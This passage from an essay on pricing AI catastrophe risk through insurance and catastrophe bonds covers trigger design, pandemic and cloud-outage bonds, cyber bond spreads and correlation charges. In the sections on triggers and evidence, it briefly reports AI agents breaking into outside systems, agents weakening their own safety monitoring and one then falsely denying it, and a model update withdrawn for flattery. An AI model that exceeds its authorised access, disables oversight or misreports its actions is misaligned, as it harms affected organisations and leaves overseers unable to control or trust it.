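where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of α from many fields, including 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, the same range for nuclear accidents and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. At 0.65, a loss ten times larger is only about 4.5 times rarer. Each tenfold step up in size then adds more to the average than the step before, and the average is infinite.

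Sharing such losses leaves each insurer worse off, however many join. If ten insurers split ten independent losses equally, each one's chance of losing more than some very high amount is about 2.2 times what it would be if it kept its own loss. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) finds that insurers facing these losses would not share them in equilibrium. But everybody can gain if the insurers pass their losses to outsiders who have none of their own and can tolerate more risk. This is a decent theoretical argument for selling AI risk to bond investors instead of sharing it among reinsurers, at least if those investors don't also own a lot of AI shares.

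*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) objects that such results rest on an unusual idea of risk. Normally a risky loss is one that strays far from its average, but when the average is infinite, a loss can only fall below it, which is good for whoever bears the loss. The objection is fair mathematically but doesn't help an insurer much, since an insurer with fixed capital cares about the chance that losses exceed that capital.

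Policy limits are a better reason for doubt, because a contract that pays at most $50 million has a finite average loss however heavy the tail of the customer's own losses. Chen and his co-authors find that diversification can still do harm when losses have a cap, but only if the cap is high enough. Earthquake losses have some of the heaviest tails on the list, and reinsurers and bond investors cover them every year in layers.

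AI meets some of the trap's conditions. Insurers have limited liability, and severe AI losses may well have tails as heavy as cyber losses, though nobody has the data to check. But pooling enough independent risks would solve the trap. The pool in the example needed about ten such risks, but three providers account for most foundation model use. If one provider's failure caused all ten insurers' losses at once, the pool would fail 1% of the time, as often as each insurer alone, so getting everyone to join would achieve nothing.

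I therefore expect the trap to matter most for large failures at many separate companies, such as agents that each cause a disaster for a different bank. To cover losses from a flaw in one dominant model, the market needs more outside capital or fewer customers exposed to that flaw.

### What accumulation limits do to the price

Insurers don't simply accept an $800 million loss and charge $73,200. They change the contract or the mix of customers. The 1,000 policies show how much difference this makes:

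| Arrangement | Expected loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims, full cover | $10 million | $19 million | $10,700 |
| One shared provider, full cover | $10 million | $800 million | $73,200 |
| Customers split evenly among three providers | $10 million | $275 million | $31,000 |
| One provider, limit cut to $100,000 per policy | $1 million | $80 million | $7,300 |
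| One provider, its failure excluded | $2 million | $6 million | $2,300 |
| One provider, $100 million cap on all claims from its failure | $3 million | $102 million | $10,900 |

Splitting customers among providers is the only one of these measures that lowers the premium without reducing cover, but the saving depends on the providers failing independently. Lockton Re and Armilla want underwriters to measure how many customers share a model, according to a summary of their report in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* (Si, 2026).

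Insurers may be tempted to take on many customers of the least reliable provider. In the simulated portfolio that Lopez and Nkameni studied, premiums were proportional to expected losses, so these customers brought in a lot of income. The calculation that balanced profit against risk usually gave their provider the largest share of the portfolio, even though it penalized losses in a crisis. The premium on a portfolio like this depends as much on the insurer's mix of customers as on any one provider.

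Insurers today usually contain their AI exposure with low policy limits and exclusions, which Trout and colleagues regard as crude but effective. In the example, a limit leaves the price per dollar of cover unchanged at 7.3 cents, because every claim reaches the limit. The price can still reflect how often the provider fails, but not whether a typical victim loses $100,000 or $100 million.

Excluding the provider's failure also removes that information. The $2,300 premium would be the same whether the provider failed every ten years or never. In practice the premium might still reflect some of that information, because exclusions are hard to enforce. Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer may have to rerun the customer's prompts on the underlying model, without the customer's own software, to find out whether the model or the software caused the error. An insurer that expects to lose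 some disputes over the cause should charge a little for them.

An aggregate cap limits what an insurer or reinsurer pays for all claims from one event or one year. In the example, 800 companies would share the $100 million cap after a failure, receiving $125,000 each on policies that nominally pay $1 million. The price still depends on how likely the provider is to fail, but it would hardly change if a failure hit 400 companies instead of 800, because claims would reach the cap either way.

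Leung and colleagues expect explicit caps and provider exclusions to arrive well before any government scheme. They consider Munich Re's aiSure an early version of this approach. It limits each performance guarantee, charges by volume of use and requires regular reports, which could reveal a cluster of failures while it is still growing.

The capped premium of $10,900 is almost the same as the $10,700 premium for full cover when claims are independent. An outsider who saw only the premium and the $1 million stated on the policy could not tell a safe market from one in which a single failure would leave most customers with an eighth of what they expected. Even without a cap, doubling the provider's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 2% raises the premium only from $73,200 to about $81,000, because most of the premium pays for capital.

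## Defining the event that triggers payment

In that example, the 1,000 companies could claim whenever their AI provider failed, on the assumption that everybody would recognise a failure. A real contract has to define the event in advance, in words that the buyer and the investor will read the same way despite their opposing interests in whether it pays out.

### One hurricane, four triggers

Catastrophe bonds use four main kinds of trigger. Suppose a hurricane costs the sponsor of the invented bond $560 million. The bond covers losses from $500 million to $600 million, so the sponsor needs $60 million. What it receives depends on the trigger:

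| Trigger | The contract's test | Result for this hurricane | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's own loss (indemnity) | The sponsor's claims exceed $500 million | $560 million | $60 million |
| Industry loss | All insurers' claims exceed $25 billion, with full payment at $30 billion | $26 billion | $20 million |
| Measured parameter (parametric) | Wind speed at landfall reaches 130 mph | 127 mph | Nothing |
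| Modelled loss | An agreed model, run on the storm's track and the sponsor's policies, gives more than $500 million | $580 million | $80 million |

The sponsor normally bears 2% of the industry's claims, which is why its industry trigger starts at $25 billion. This storm hit the towns where the sponsor sells most of its policies, so it bore a larger share of the claims. The gap between the $60 million it needed and the sum it received is an example of basis risk. The error can also favour the sponsor, as it does under the modelled-loss trigger.

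A trigger based on the sponsor's own loss has almost no basis risk, but investors must wait while the sponsor settles its claims. The sponsor also has less reason to fight a doubtful claim once investors are paying. A trigger based on a measured parameter avoids both problems. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool for governments announced within hours that it would pay, because the contract depended broadly on the earthquake's magnitude, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

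The other two triggers, industry loss and modelled loss, are compromises. Mariah Re used an estimate of industry losses, and investors lost their last $88 million when the modelling firm reclassified one storm. African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments, uses weather and crop data to model what a disaster response will cost, and pays if the estimate passes an agreed threshold. *Innovative health financing for refugees* reports that Mauritania, Niger and Senegal received the pool's first payouts, $26 million in all. The model may misidentify who needs help, but the governments and the pool agreed to use it before the disaster.

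### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The World Bank wanted a fund that would pay while an outbreak was still cheap to stop. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said in 2017 that cash would now go out with the first Ebola case.

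Part of the money came from pandemic bonds, which the World Bank (2017) sold on June 28, 2017. Investors bought $320 million of them, and reinsurers and others took on another $105 million of the same risk through swaps, contracts that provide similar protection without a bond. Donor governments paid the premiums and the world's poorest countries would receive any payout. The bonds came in two classes, whose expected losses appear in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*:

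| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Spread over Libor, a benchmark interest rate | 6.50% | 11.10% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Multiple | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Maximum loss from a coronavirus | 16.67% of principal | 100% of principal |

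Investors applied for far more of the pandemic bonds than were on sale. The 386-page prospectus set separate rules for each disease. For Ebola, Artemis reported that Class B investors would lose 30% of their principal after more than 250 confirmed deaths, 60% after more than 750, and all of it after 2,500 or more. They would lose money only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country and the number of cases was growing fast enough.

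The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 had killed more than 250 people by December of that year. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 and spread to Uganda. Based on total deaths alone, Class B should have paid 60%, or $90 million including the swaps. But too few people died in Uganda to trigger a payment, so the bonds paid nothing. The outbreak eventually killed almost 2,300 people in Congo. The Center for Global Development points out that Uganda may have had more deaths than were recorded. A separate donor fund, which a committee could release at its discretion, provided $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for a smaller one earlier in 2018.

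COVID-19 did release the bond money. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak;
- the running total of cases had reached 250;
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases;
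- cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

By March 2, 2020, some dealers were looking for bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for Class B, so the market already treated its loss as nearly certain. But when AIR Worldwide, which had modelled the bonds and now decided whether they paid, ran the growth test in early April, the result was negative. Artemis suggests that the reason may have been falling case numbers in China, which counted as a borrowing country. AIR's second report, dated April 16, found that growth had turned positive on March 31. Class B paid in full and Class A paid its 16.67%, for a total of $195.84 million with the swaps. By then COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The World Bank divided the money among 64 countries and finished transferring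 it in September.

### Was the trigger at fault?

*The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the scheme "financial goofiness". Olga Jonas, who had worked on pandemics as an economist at the Bank, argued that investors would not have bought the bonds without late, complicated triggers that made a payout less likely. The Center for Global Development questioned whether the Bank needed the cover. The Bank's lending had risen or fallen by more than the full insured sum in eight of the previous nine years.

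The World Bank replies that the money came early for the poorest countries, which had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the trigger conditions were met. That is a fair point, although countries that test few people also report few cases. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, which was less than the payout. Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven’t Paid Out* reports that earlier, during the Congo outbreak, the official in charge said the facility was working "the way it was designed to operate".

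He was right, and the price wasn't outrageous. If the swaps carried the same risk as the bonds, the model implied average payouts of about $21 million a year, compared with premiums of about $36 million. Jamaica's hurricane bond has a higher ratio of premium to expected payout than either class of these bonds. A strict trigger makes a payout less likely but also makes the cover cheaper, so Jonas's argument doesn't show that donors were overcharged.

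The World Bank's bond failed mainly because its terms did not suit its advertised purpose. An ordinary catastrophe bond repays losses after a disaster, so payment can wait until the disaster is confirmed. The World Bank's bond was supposed to pay early enough to prevent a disaster, but its rules made payment impossible for about 14 weeks. Each extra condition also raised the chance that a real emergency would not trigger payment. If a real emergency has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

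The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which had bought some of them, said his firm would probably have invested in a new series that excluded COVID-19.

### A trigger that investors keep buying

The German reinsurer Hannover Re has had more success with a much simpler trigger. Its Cumulus Re bonds cover outages at cloud providers, which could cause claims on many of the cyber policies it reinsures at once. The first bond raised $13.75 million in 2024. It would have paid out if named providers' services in certain American regions had stopped for longer than a set waiting period, according to CIR Magazine's *First ever cloud outage cat bond issued*. Hannover Re sold a $20 million bond in 2025 and a $35 million one in March 2026. The latest covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google in major American and European regions. These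 regions fall into three tiers with different payout formulas, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger*. Neither of the first two bonds paid out.

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, has records of more than 2,600 past outages, which let it estimate how often long ones happen. It measures outages from outside, so a cloud provider can't hide one, and nobody has to establish the cause. Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025) reports that bondholders get a dashboard showing the state of the relevant cloud regions in real time.

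An outage at Amazon on October 20, 2025 showed the basis risk in this design. Jain (2025) reports that it lasted 15 to 16 hours and that most cyber policies start paying after 8 to 12. Insurers could therefore owe customers for three to eight hours of lost income. The Cumulus Re bond had a 24-hour waiting period, according to Artemis, so it did not pay. CyberCube estimated insured losses from the outage at $38 million to $581 million.

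That was arguably the right result, because Hannover Re had bought cover for a catastrophe and Parametrix told Artemis that the outage was too small to count as one. But the length of an outage is only a rough guide to its cost. Twenty hours offline in the week before Christmas could easily cost shops more than 25 hours in February, but only the February outage would be long enough to trigger the bond.

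Parametrix also designs the bond, models its risk and decides whether it pays out, much as AIR did for the pandemic bonds. Holding all these roles matters less when anyone with a few servers can check whether Amazon is down. The bond also succeeded because investors are risking only $35 million, about 0.05% of the catastrophe bond market.

### Triggers proposed for AI

A bond on outages at AI model providers could copy Cumulus Re almost exactly. A monitoring firm would send each provider's models a prompt every minute and record how long any failure to respond lasted. This would detect outages but not wrong answers. The firm could also send test questions and count the errors, but a developer might learn to recognise those questions, and a model could pass the test but still fail on a customer's tasks.

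Leung and colleagues think nobody has sold an AI catastrophe bond because there is no accepted trigger. They consider several possible triggers: outages, withdrawn models, suspended services and a threshold for total claims. A hurricane's damage grows with its wind speed, but a faulty model has no obvious measure of severity, and a provider may withdraw a model for reasons that have little to do with insured losses. For example, a bond that paid whenever a provider withdrew a new model would have paid when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering.

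*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes bonds that AI developers would sponsor, with three possible triggers. The first, damages awarded by a court, should match the developer's liability closely, but it is slow. Merck's dispute over NotPetya took six and a half years to settle, more than twice the life of a typical catastrophe bond.

A second option is to base payment on total AI losses across the industry. This avoids having to decide which developer was to blame, but whoever compiles the loss index would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. If criminals use a chatbot to improve a phishing email and then steal $50 million by ordinary means, the compiler could defend counting all of the loss or none of it. Developers would also share the consequences of one another's failures, which Reti and Weil acknowledge could weaken each developer's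 incentive to be careful.

The third option is a measured event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a certain amount of resources by itself. They suggest combining this with the first option, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would prevent the bond from maturing and repaying investors before the case ended. But victims would wait just as long as under a court trigger, and they would get nothing if the technical test missed the disaster, even if the developer was clearly liable.

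Another proposal lets each developer write its own trigger, since nobody can list in advance everything an AI system might do wrong. The developer would have to publish its definition before selling the bond, auditors would rate it, and investors would demand a higher yield if it was weak. This may discourage vague wording, because investors dislike uncertainty about when they will lose money, but it won't discourage narrow wording. A bond that paid only after a very unlikely event would be almost useless to victims and very safe to own, so investors would accept a low yield on it. Pressure for a broader trigger would have to come from customers or regulators.

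### Testing a trigger on the incidents of 2026

One natural choice of measured event is an AI system gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. This sounds like an early stage of a loss of control, and several incidents in 2026 would have met the definition.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the incident unacceptable but its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real companies or organisations during cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

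In total, six events in one year could have triggered the bond, with little financial loss to anyone. A $100 million bond that paid in full at the first break-in would have given its sponsor close to $100 million more than the sponsor had lost. Investors who expected several such events a year would demand a spread near 100%, and at that price the sponsor would do about as well to save the money instead of buying cover.

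Even these cases could be disputed. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The sponsor would say that the real systems' owners had never authorised access. Investors could reply that people had ordered the attack and a person had made the mistake, so the AI system had only done as it was told. The wording also doesn't distinguish between a model that escapes its developer and a criminal who uses an AI agent to rob a hospital.

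The sponsor could tighten the definition, but each option has a drawback. Requiring $500 million of damage would rule out all six incidents, but it would turn the measured event into a loss trigger, which would delay payment. Requiring that no human gave the order would make the payout depend on the developer's internal logs. Outsiders might be able to count the systems breached, but a threshold of 1,000 would exclude a single break-in that shut down a power grid.

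The trigger would also miss some catastrophes. Suppose 20,000 companies let the same AI agent pay their suppliers. A faulty update makes it send money to the wrong accounts for three days, and the companies lose an average of $250,000 each that they can't recover, or $5 billion in total. But every company had given the agent access to its bank account, so there was no unauthorised access and the bond pays nothing.

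Other triggers would handle the two cases differently:

| Trigger | The six break-ins | The faulty payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to outside systems | Pays, for little loss | Pays nothing |
| Model provider offline for 24 hours | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, because the model keeps running |
| Provider withdraws a new model within a month | Pays nothing, unless the provider withdraws one in response | Pays if the provider withdraws the update |
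| AI losses across the industry above $1 billion | Pays nothing | Pays once somebody has counted the losses |
| Court awards above $1 billion | Pays nothing | Pays years later, if the developer is liable |

The two triggers based on money give the right answer in both cases, but they are the slowest. The delay is tolerable if the purpose is to compensate victims eventually, but it makes the payout much less useful to a company that has just lost its payroll money, or to a government that wants funds to contain an AI failure while it is still spreading.

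### Who holds the evidence

Payment on a hurricane bond can depend on barometer readings, which neither the issuer nor the investors control. The pandemic bonds relied on case and death counts that governments passed to the World Health Organization, so a country that failed to find its own cases could delay its payout. The problem is worse with AI because the developer often holds most of the evidence. It has the logs, knows which version of the model was running, and can describe a failure as a defect, a customer's mistake or misuse by an outsider.

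The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September. If a bond had matured in July, its investors might have had their money back before anyone outside OpenAI knew the trigger had been met. A contract can allow for late discoveries by holding the collateral longer, but investors will charge for the extra months.

Whether a developer wants to report an incident depends partly on who gets the payout. If an insurer sponsors the bond, the developer gains nothing by reporting and may expose itself to lawsuits. A developer that sponsors the bond itself has a reason to report a large failure and perhaps to exaggerate it. In Reti and Weil's design, the developer is the sponsor, but its yearly payments rise if an index of its safety practices gets worse. That gives it a motive not to report small incidents, which investors would need to know about to judge the chance of a large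 one. Reti and Weil would require public disclosure and outside audits, which should help if auditors can see the original logs and not just the developer's summary.

Even an honest developer may not have a complete record. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A trigger that depends on logs is least reliable for systems that can alter them, and those systems are also the most likely to cause a loss of control.

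An outside firm could store copies of the logs where neither the developer nor its models can change them. That would settle what an agent did, but the parties could still argue about whether it counted as a failure. Customers' bank records and insurance claims are harder for a developer to influence, but someone has to collect them from thousands of companies and decide which losses the model caused.

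## Turning an expected loss into a price

Once a contract defines the event, a modelling firm can estimate the expected loss, and the sponsor and investors can agree on a spread. Roughly,

spread = expected loss + charges for tied-up capital, correlation with other assets, model uncertainty and illiquidity.

Investors bid a single price, so nobody can observe the four charges separately. For a new kind of risk, the charges together can make up nine-tenths of that price.

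### What investors charge for

Investors want compensation for the returns they could have earned elsewhere on their collateral. In an ideal market this charge would be small, because higher returns elsewhere carry their own risks. In practice, a limited number of specialist funds buy most catastrophe bonds, so the charge rises when those funds are short of money.

This charge doesn't shrink as the probability of loss falls. If investors want 5% a year for tying up their money, and we ignore the other charges, a bond with a 2% expected loss pays 7%, or 3.5 times its expected loss. A bond with a 0.5% expected loss pays 5.5%, or 11 times. So a high multiple on a remote layer doesn't necessarily mean that investors distrust the model.

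The money can also stay tied up past the maturity date while the sponsor counts its claims. A three-year bond with a 9% annual spread pays a total spread of 27%. If the sponsor holds the collateral for a fourth year without paying a spread, the spread averages 6.75% a year.

The correlation charge compensates investors for losing money when their other assets are also falling. It is close to zero for most hurricanes but could be the largest of the four for AI.

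A charge for model uncertainty is harder to justify. Suppose investors think the true expected loss is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. An investor who cares only about the average, 2%, would charge no more than if the expected loss were known to be 2%. But the same modelling error may affect all ten cyber bonds in a fund. The sponsor also knows its own customers better than investors do, and may be most eager to sell when the model's estimate is too low. A cautious investor might therefore price the bond as if 3.5% were correct, which adds 1.5 percentage points.

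Pain reports that the first cyber bonds paid over 8 times their expected loss on average, compared with about 4 times for bonds covering other hard-to-model risks such as meteorites and volcanoes. So modelling difficulty can't explain the whole price. Part of the rest may be a novelty premium, an extra return for buying something unfamiliar.

Investors don't always charge extra for uncertainty. The first two bonds dedicated to wildfire, in 2018, paid only slightly more than other bonds with similar expected losses, perhaps because investors thought they understood fires. Three months after one of these bonds, Cal Phoenix Re, went on sale, the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise, California, and investors lost their entire $200 million. One loss could be bad luck, but a low charge for uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the model is good.

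Illiquidity matters most to investors who may need to sell early. Pain estimates that 10 to 15 investors took part in the early cyber deals, while a natural catastrophe bond may have 30 to 40. If a fund estimates a 30% chance that it will have to sell early, and expects to lose 5% of the price if it does, it needs another 0.5% a year on a three-year bond. Pension funds that plan to hold the bond to maturity can earn this extra return without bearing much of the cost.

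### Beazley's cyber bonds

The best evidence on how investors price a new, correlated risk comes from Beazley, a London insurer that specialises in cyber cover. Its PoleStar Re bonds pay when a single cyber event costs Beazley more than a set amount. The trade publication Artemis gives the terms of the first four deals in its directory entries *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-1)*, *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-2)*, *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-3)* and *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*. Beazley began marketing a fifth in November, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

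| Bond | Date | Layer of Beazley's loss | Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-1 | December 2023 | $500–800 million | $140 million | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| 2024-2 | May 2024 | Probably the same | $160 million | 1.26% | 13.25% | 10.5 |
| 2024-3 | September 2024 | $800 million–1.2 billion | $210 million | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| 2026-1, Class A | December 2025 | $1–1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
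| 2026-1, Class B | December 2025 | $600 million–1 billion | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| 2026-1, Class C | December 2025 | $500–600 million | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Series 5 | On sale from November 2026 | – | Target of $200 million or more | – | – | – |

The multiple halved between the first bond and Class C, but Class C is much more likely to lose money, and multiples are usually lower on riskier layers. Class B is a better match for the first bond because their expected losses are almost equal. The spread fell from 13% to 9%, and the multiple fell by a third. Class A is the closest match for 2024-3, and there too the spread fell by a third.

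The deals can also be compared by holding the layer constant. The modelled chance of an event that costs Beazley more than $500 million rose from 1.71% a year in the first deal to 2.33% in the fourth, probably in part because Beazley had sold more cyber policies. Interpolating between Classes B and C gives the original $500–800 million layer an expected loss of about 1.7% and a spread of about 10% in December 2025. Beazley could therefore have bought the same protection for roughly a quarter less, although the modelled chance that it would pay out was now a third higher.

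A large part of the price hardly depends on the modelled probability. The best-fit line through the three classes of 2026-1 gives a spread of about 5% at zero expected loss. The fit uses only three points, and the true relationship is probably a curve, but Beazley would apparently have had to pay several percent a year even for cover that was almost certain not to pay out under the model.

### Learning or cheap capital

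Gallagher Securities, which structured all four completed deals, says the "innovation premium" on cyber bonds has disappeared, but colleagues at its parent broker wrote in the same report that it was "steadily eroding". Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, which quotes both, finds that cyber bonds still pay a good deal more than property bonds with similar expected losses.

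For its first deal, Beazley gave investors results from two modelling firms that had both seen its detailed policy data. It also spent years explaining what cyber policies cover. The rating agency AM Best suspects that this openness lowered multiples more than fading novelty did, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. If so, a new sponsor might not get Beazley's prices.

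Investors learned mostly about Beazley and its contracts, because the bonds' record is weak evidence of how often a cyber catastrophe happens. The first bond matured in January 2026 (Bermuda Stock Exchange, *Delisting of PoleStar Re Ltd Series 2024-1 Class A*, 2026). It had a 97% chance of getting through its two years without a loss if the model was right, and still had an 84% chance if the true risk was five times as high.

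The other explanation for the fall is cheap capital. In the last quarter of 2023, when Beazley sold its first bond, natural catastrophe bonds paid an average of 3.4 times their expected loss, according to Artemis. Two years later the average across the whole market was 2.44, a drop of 28%. If cheap capital lowered every multiple by the same proportion, PoleStar's would have fallen from 10.3 to 7.4. Class B's actual multiple was 6.9, so cheap capital would explain about 85% of the fall.

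Cheap capital explains a much smaller share of PoleStar's four-point fall if it takes the same number of points off every spread. At those average multiples, the spread on a natural catastrophe bond with a 1.3% expected loss would have fallen from 4.4% to 3.2%. That 1.2-point drop is 30% of PoleStar's.

The higher figure seems more accurate, because cyber bonds in general didn't become cheaper relative to the rest of the market. Their average multiple was 2.1 times that of natural catastrophe bonds in late 2023, and 2.7 times that of the whole market in late 2025. These averages combine different layers, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

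The supply of capital can move prices this much. Intelligent Insurer reported that the average multiple across all catastrophe bonds rose from 3.21 in the first half of 2022 to 5.00 in the second, and the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes can't have changed that much in six months. Specialists don't predict these swings well, either. In 2024 AM Best didn't expect multiples to fall much further, according to Artemis' *Cat bond loss multiples unlikely to fall. Capital motivated to stay disciplined*, but they fell afterward.

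Investor demand for Beazley's bonds also changed. In December 2023 Beazley nearly doubled the size of its first deal, from $75 million to $140 million, but had to pay the top of the price range it had offered. Two years later it increased a deal from $200 million to $300 million and paid less than the middle of the range on all three classes, according to Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*. This change fits either explanation.

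The fifth bond should be more informative, because it is the first since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In July, the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds could withstand the disruption from Mythos (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Meanwhile, capital is still getting cheaper. Spreads across the market fell again in November, apart from a small rise in the last week (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*). If PoleStar's spread falls too, after a year in which attackers gained much better tools, cheap capital will look like the better explanation. A bad hurricane season would be a better test. If property multiples then rise and PoleStar's goes back towards 10, investors hadn't learned very much.

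### Reti and Weil's AI bond

Reti and Weil's proposal in AI Frontiers is the most detailed attempt so far to put a price on an AI catastrophe bond. They estimate an expected loss of 2% a year and calculate the developer's yearly payment as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover.

They call the 4 to 6 a "risk multiple" but add the expected loss separately. Their bond therefore pays 5 to 7 times its expected loss, which is the usual definition of a multiple and the figure to compare with other bonds. The low end of their range is nearly the same as the price of PoleStar's Class C.

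They then suppose that five large developers each pay $10 million a year. The $50 million total would buy

$50 million ÷ 14% = $357 million, up to $50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million.

A disaster that did $100 billion of damage would exhaust this cover, and victims would receive 0.36–0.5 cents per dollar lost. Reti and Weil describe the sum as a starting point and think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, which would raise the payment to 3–5 cents. Covering the full $100 billion at their price would cost $10–14 billion a year and require more capital than the whole catastrophe bond market holds.

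The 2% is the weakest part of the calculation, because they don't derive it from a model. At 5 to 7 times the expected loss, $50 million a year would buy:

| Expected loss | Yearly payment | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1–1.4% | $3.6–5 billion |
| 1% | 5–7% | $710 million–1 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $360–500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $140–200 million |
| 10% | 50–70% | $70–100 million |

The first row is almost certainly unattainable. If AI investors wanted about 5% even for a very remote risk, as PoleStar's investors did, $50 million would buy at most about $1 billion of cover, however safe the technology was.

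Even a low hazard rate can lead to the lower rows if it grows quickly. If the rate started at 2% a year and doubled every year, the chance of loss over three years would be 18%, an average of about 6% a year, compared with 6% over the whole three years at a constant 2%.

The estimate also depends on whether the 2% applies to each developer or to all five together. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that uses up the shared fund. The fund then has a 9.6% chance a year of losing everything, and the same multiples would reduce the cover to $74–104 million. Five separate bonds would avoid this higher risk, but each would provide only $71–100 million. The shared fund could provide the full $360–500 million after any one developer's failure only if each developer's risk were about 0.4% a year.

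### When the disaster also hits shares and credit

Unlike most hurricanes, a large AI failure could also lower the value of investors' other assets, because customers might abandon the technology and governments might restrict it.

Standard asset pricing shows how much this should add to the spread. Let p be the yearly chance that the bond loses everything, and let k be the value to the investor of an extra dollar after the event, compared with an extra dollar in a normal year. The spread that exactly compensates the investor, before any other charges, is

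p × k ÷ (1 − p + p × k).

If the disaster doesn't affect the investor's other wealth, k is 1 and the spread equals the expected loss. Otherwise k depends on how strongly the investor dislikes risk. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/W³, where W is total wealth. With a 2% chance of losing everything:

| Fall in the investor's other wealth | k | Spread before other charges |
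|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.7% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 14.0% |

The correlation charge, which is the difference from 2%, is modest if the failure causes an ordinary bad year for a pension fund. It reaches 3.6 points if the fund loses 30%, which is worse than most pension funds did in 2008. Reti and Weil mention the correlation but don't charge for it separately. Adding 3.6 points to their 10–14% would give roughly 14–18% and cut the cover to between $280 million and $370 million. The true adjustment might be smaller, because their allowance for uncertainty may already include part of this charge.

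The investment boom in AI makes a broad market fall more likely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026, warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to reach others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer at the same time.

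Funds that own no technology shares may still be exposed to AI companies through their lending. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies. The Bank of England expects AI companies to borrow more in 2027, including through riskier corporate loans and private credit funds. It also notes that banks and other financial firms increasingly rely on the same technology providers, so a failure at one provider could disrupt them directly as well as through their investments.

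The Bank's warning concerns financial stress from any cause, and AI shares could crash without any system failing. The warning doesn't give the probability that a crash would coincide with a bond's trigger. Past cyber attacks give some reason for optimism. Pain cites a Guy Carpenter study that found large cyber events had little lasting effect on American share prices, about the same as major hurricanes. But investors care about events big enough to cause a loss on a bond like PoleStar, and none of the events studied was that big.

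An AI bond's correlation with financial markets therefore depends on its trigger and its layer. If one provider went offline for a day, its rivals might gain customers, and a diversified fund could roughly break even. A bond that paid only after $50 billion of damage would have a lower expected loss, but much of that loss would come when its investors' other assets were also falling. Investors in hurricane bonds can move to a higher layer to make a loss rarer without making it coincide with a market crash, but investors in AI bonds may have to accept that a rarer loss is more likely to come during one.

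### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could buy AI bonds and short sell technology shares at the same time. Short selling means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. If an AI disaster makes the shares fall, the profit on the short sale offsets the loss on the bond.

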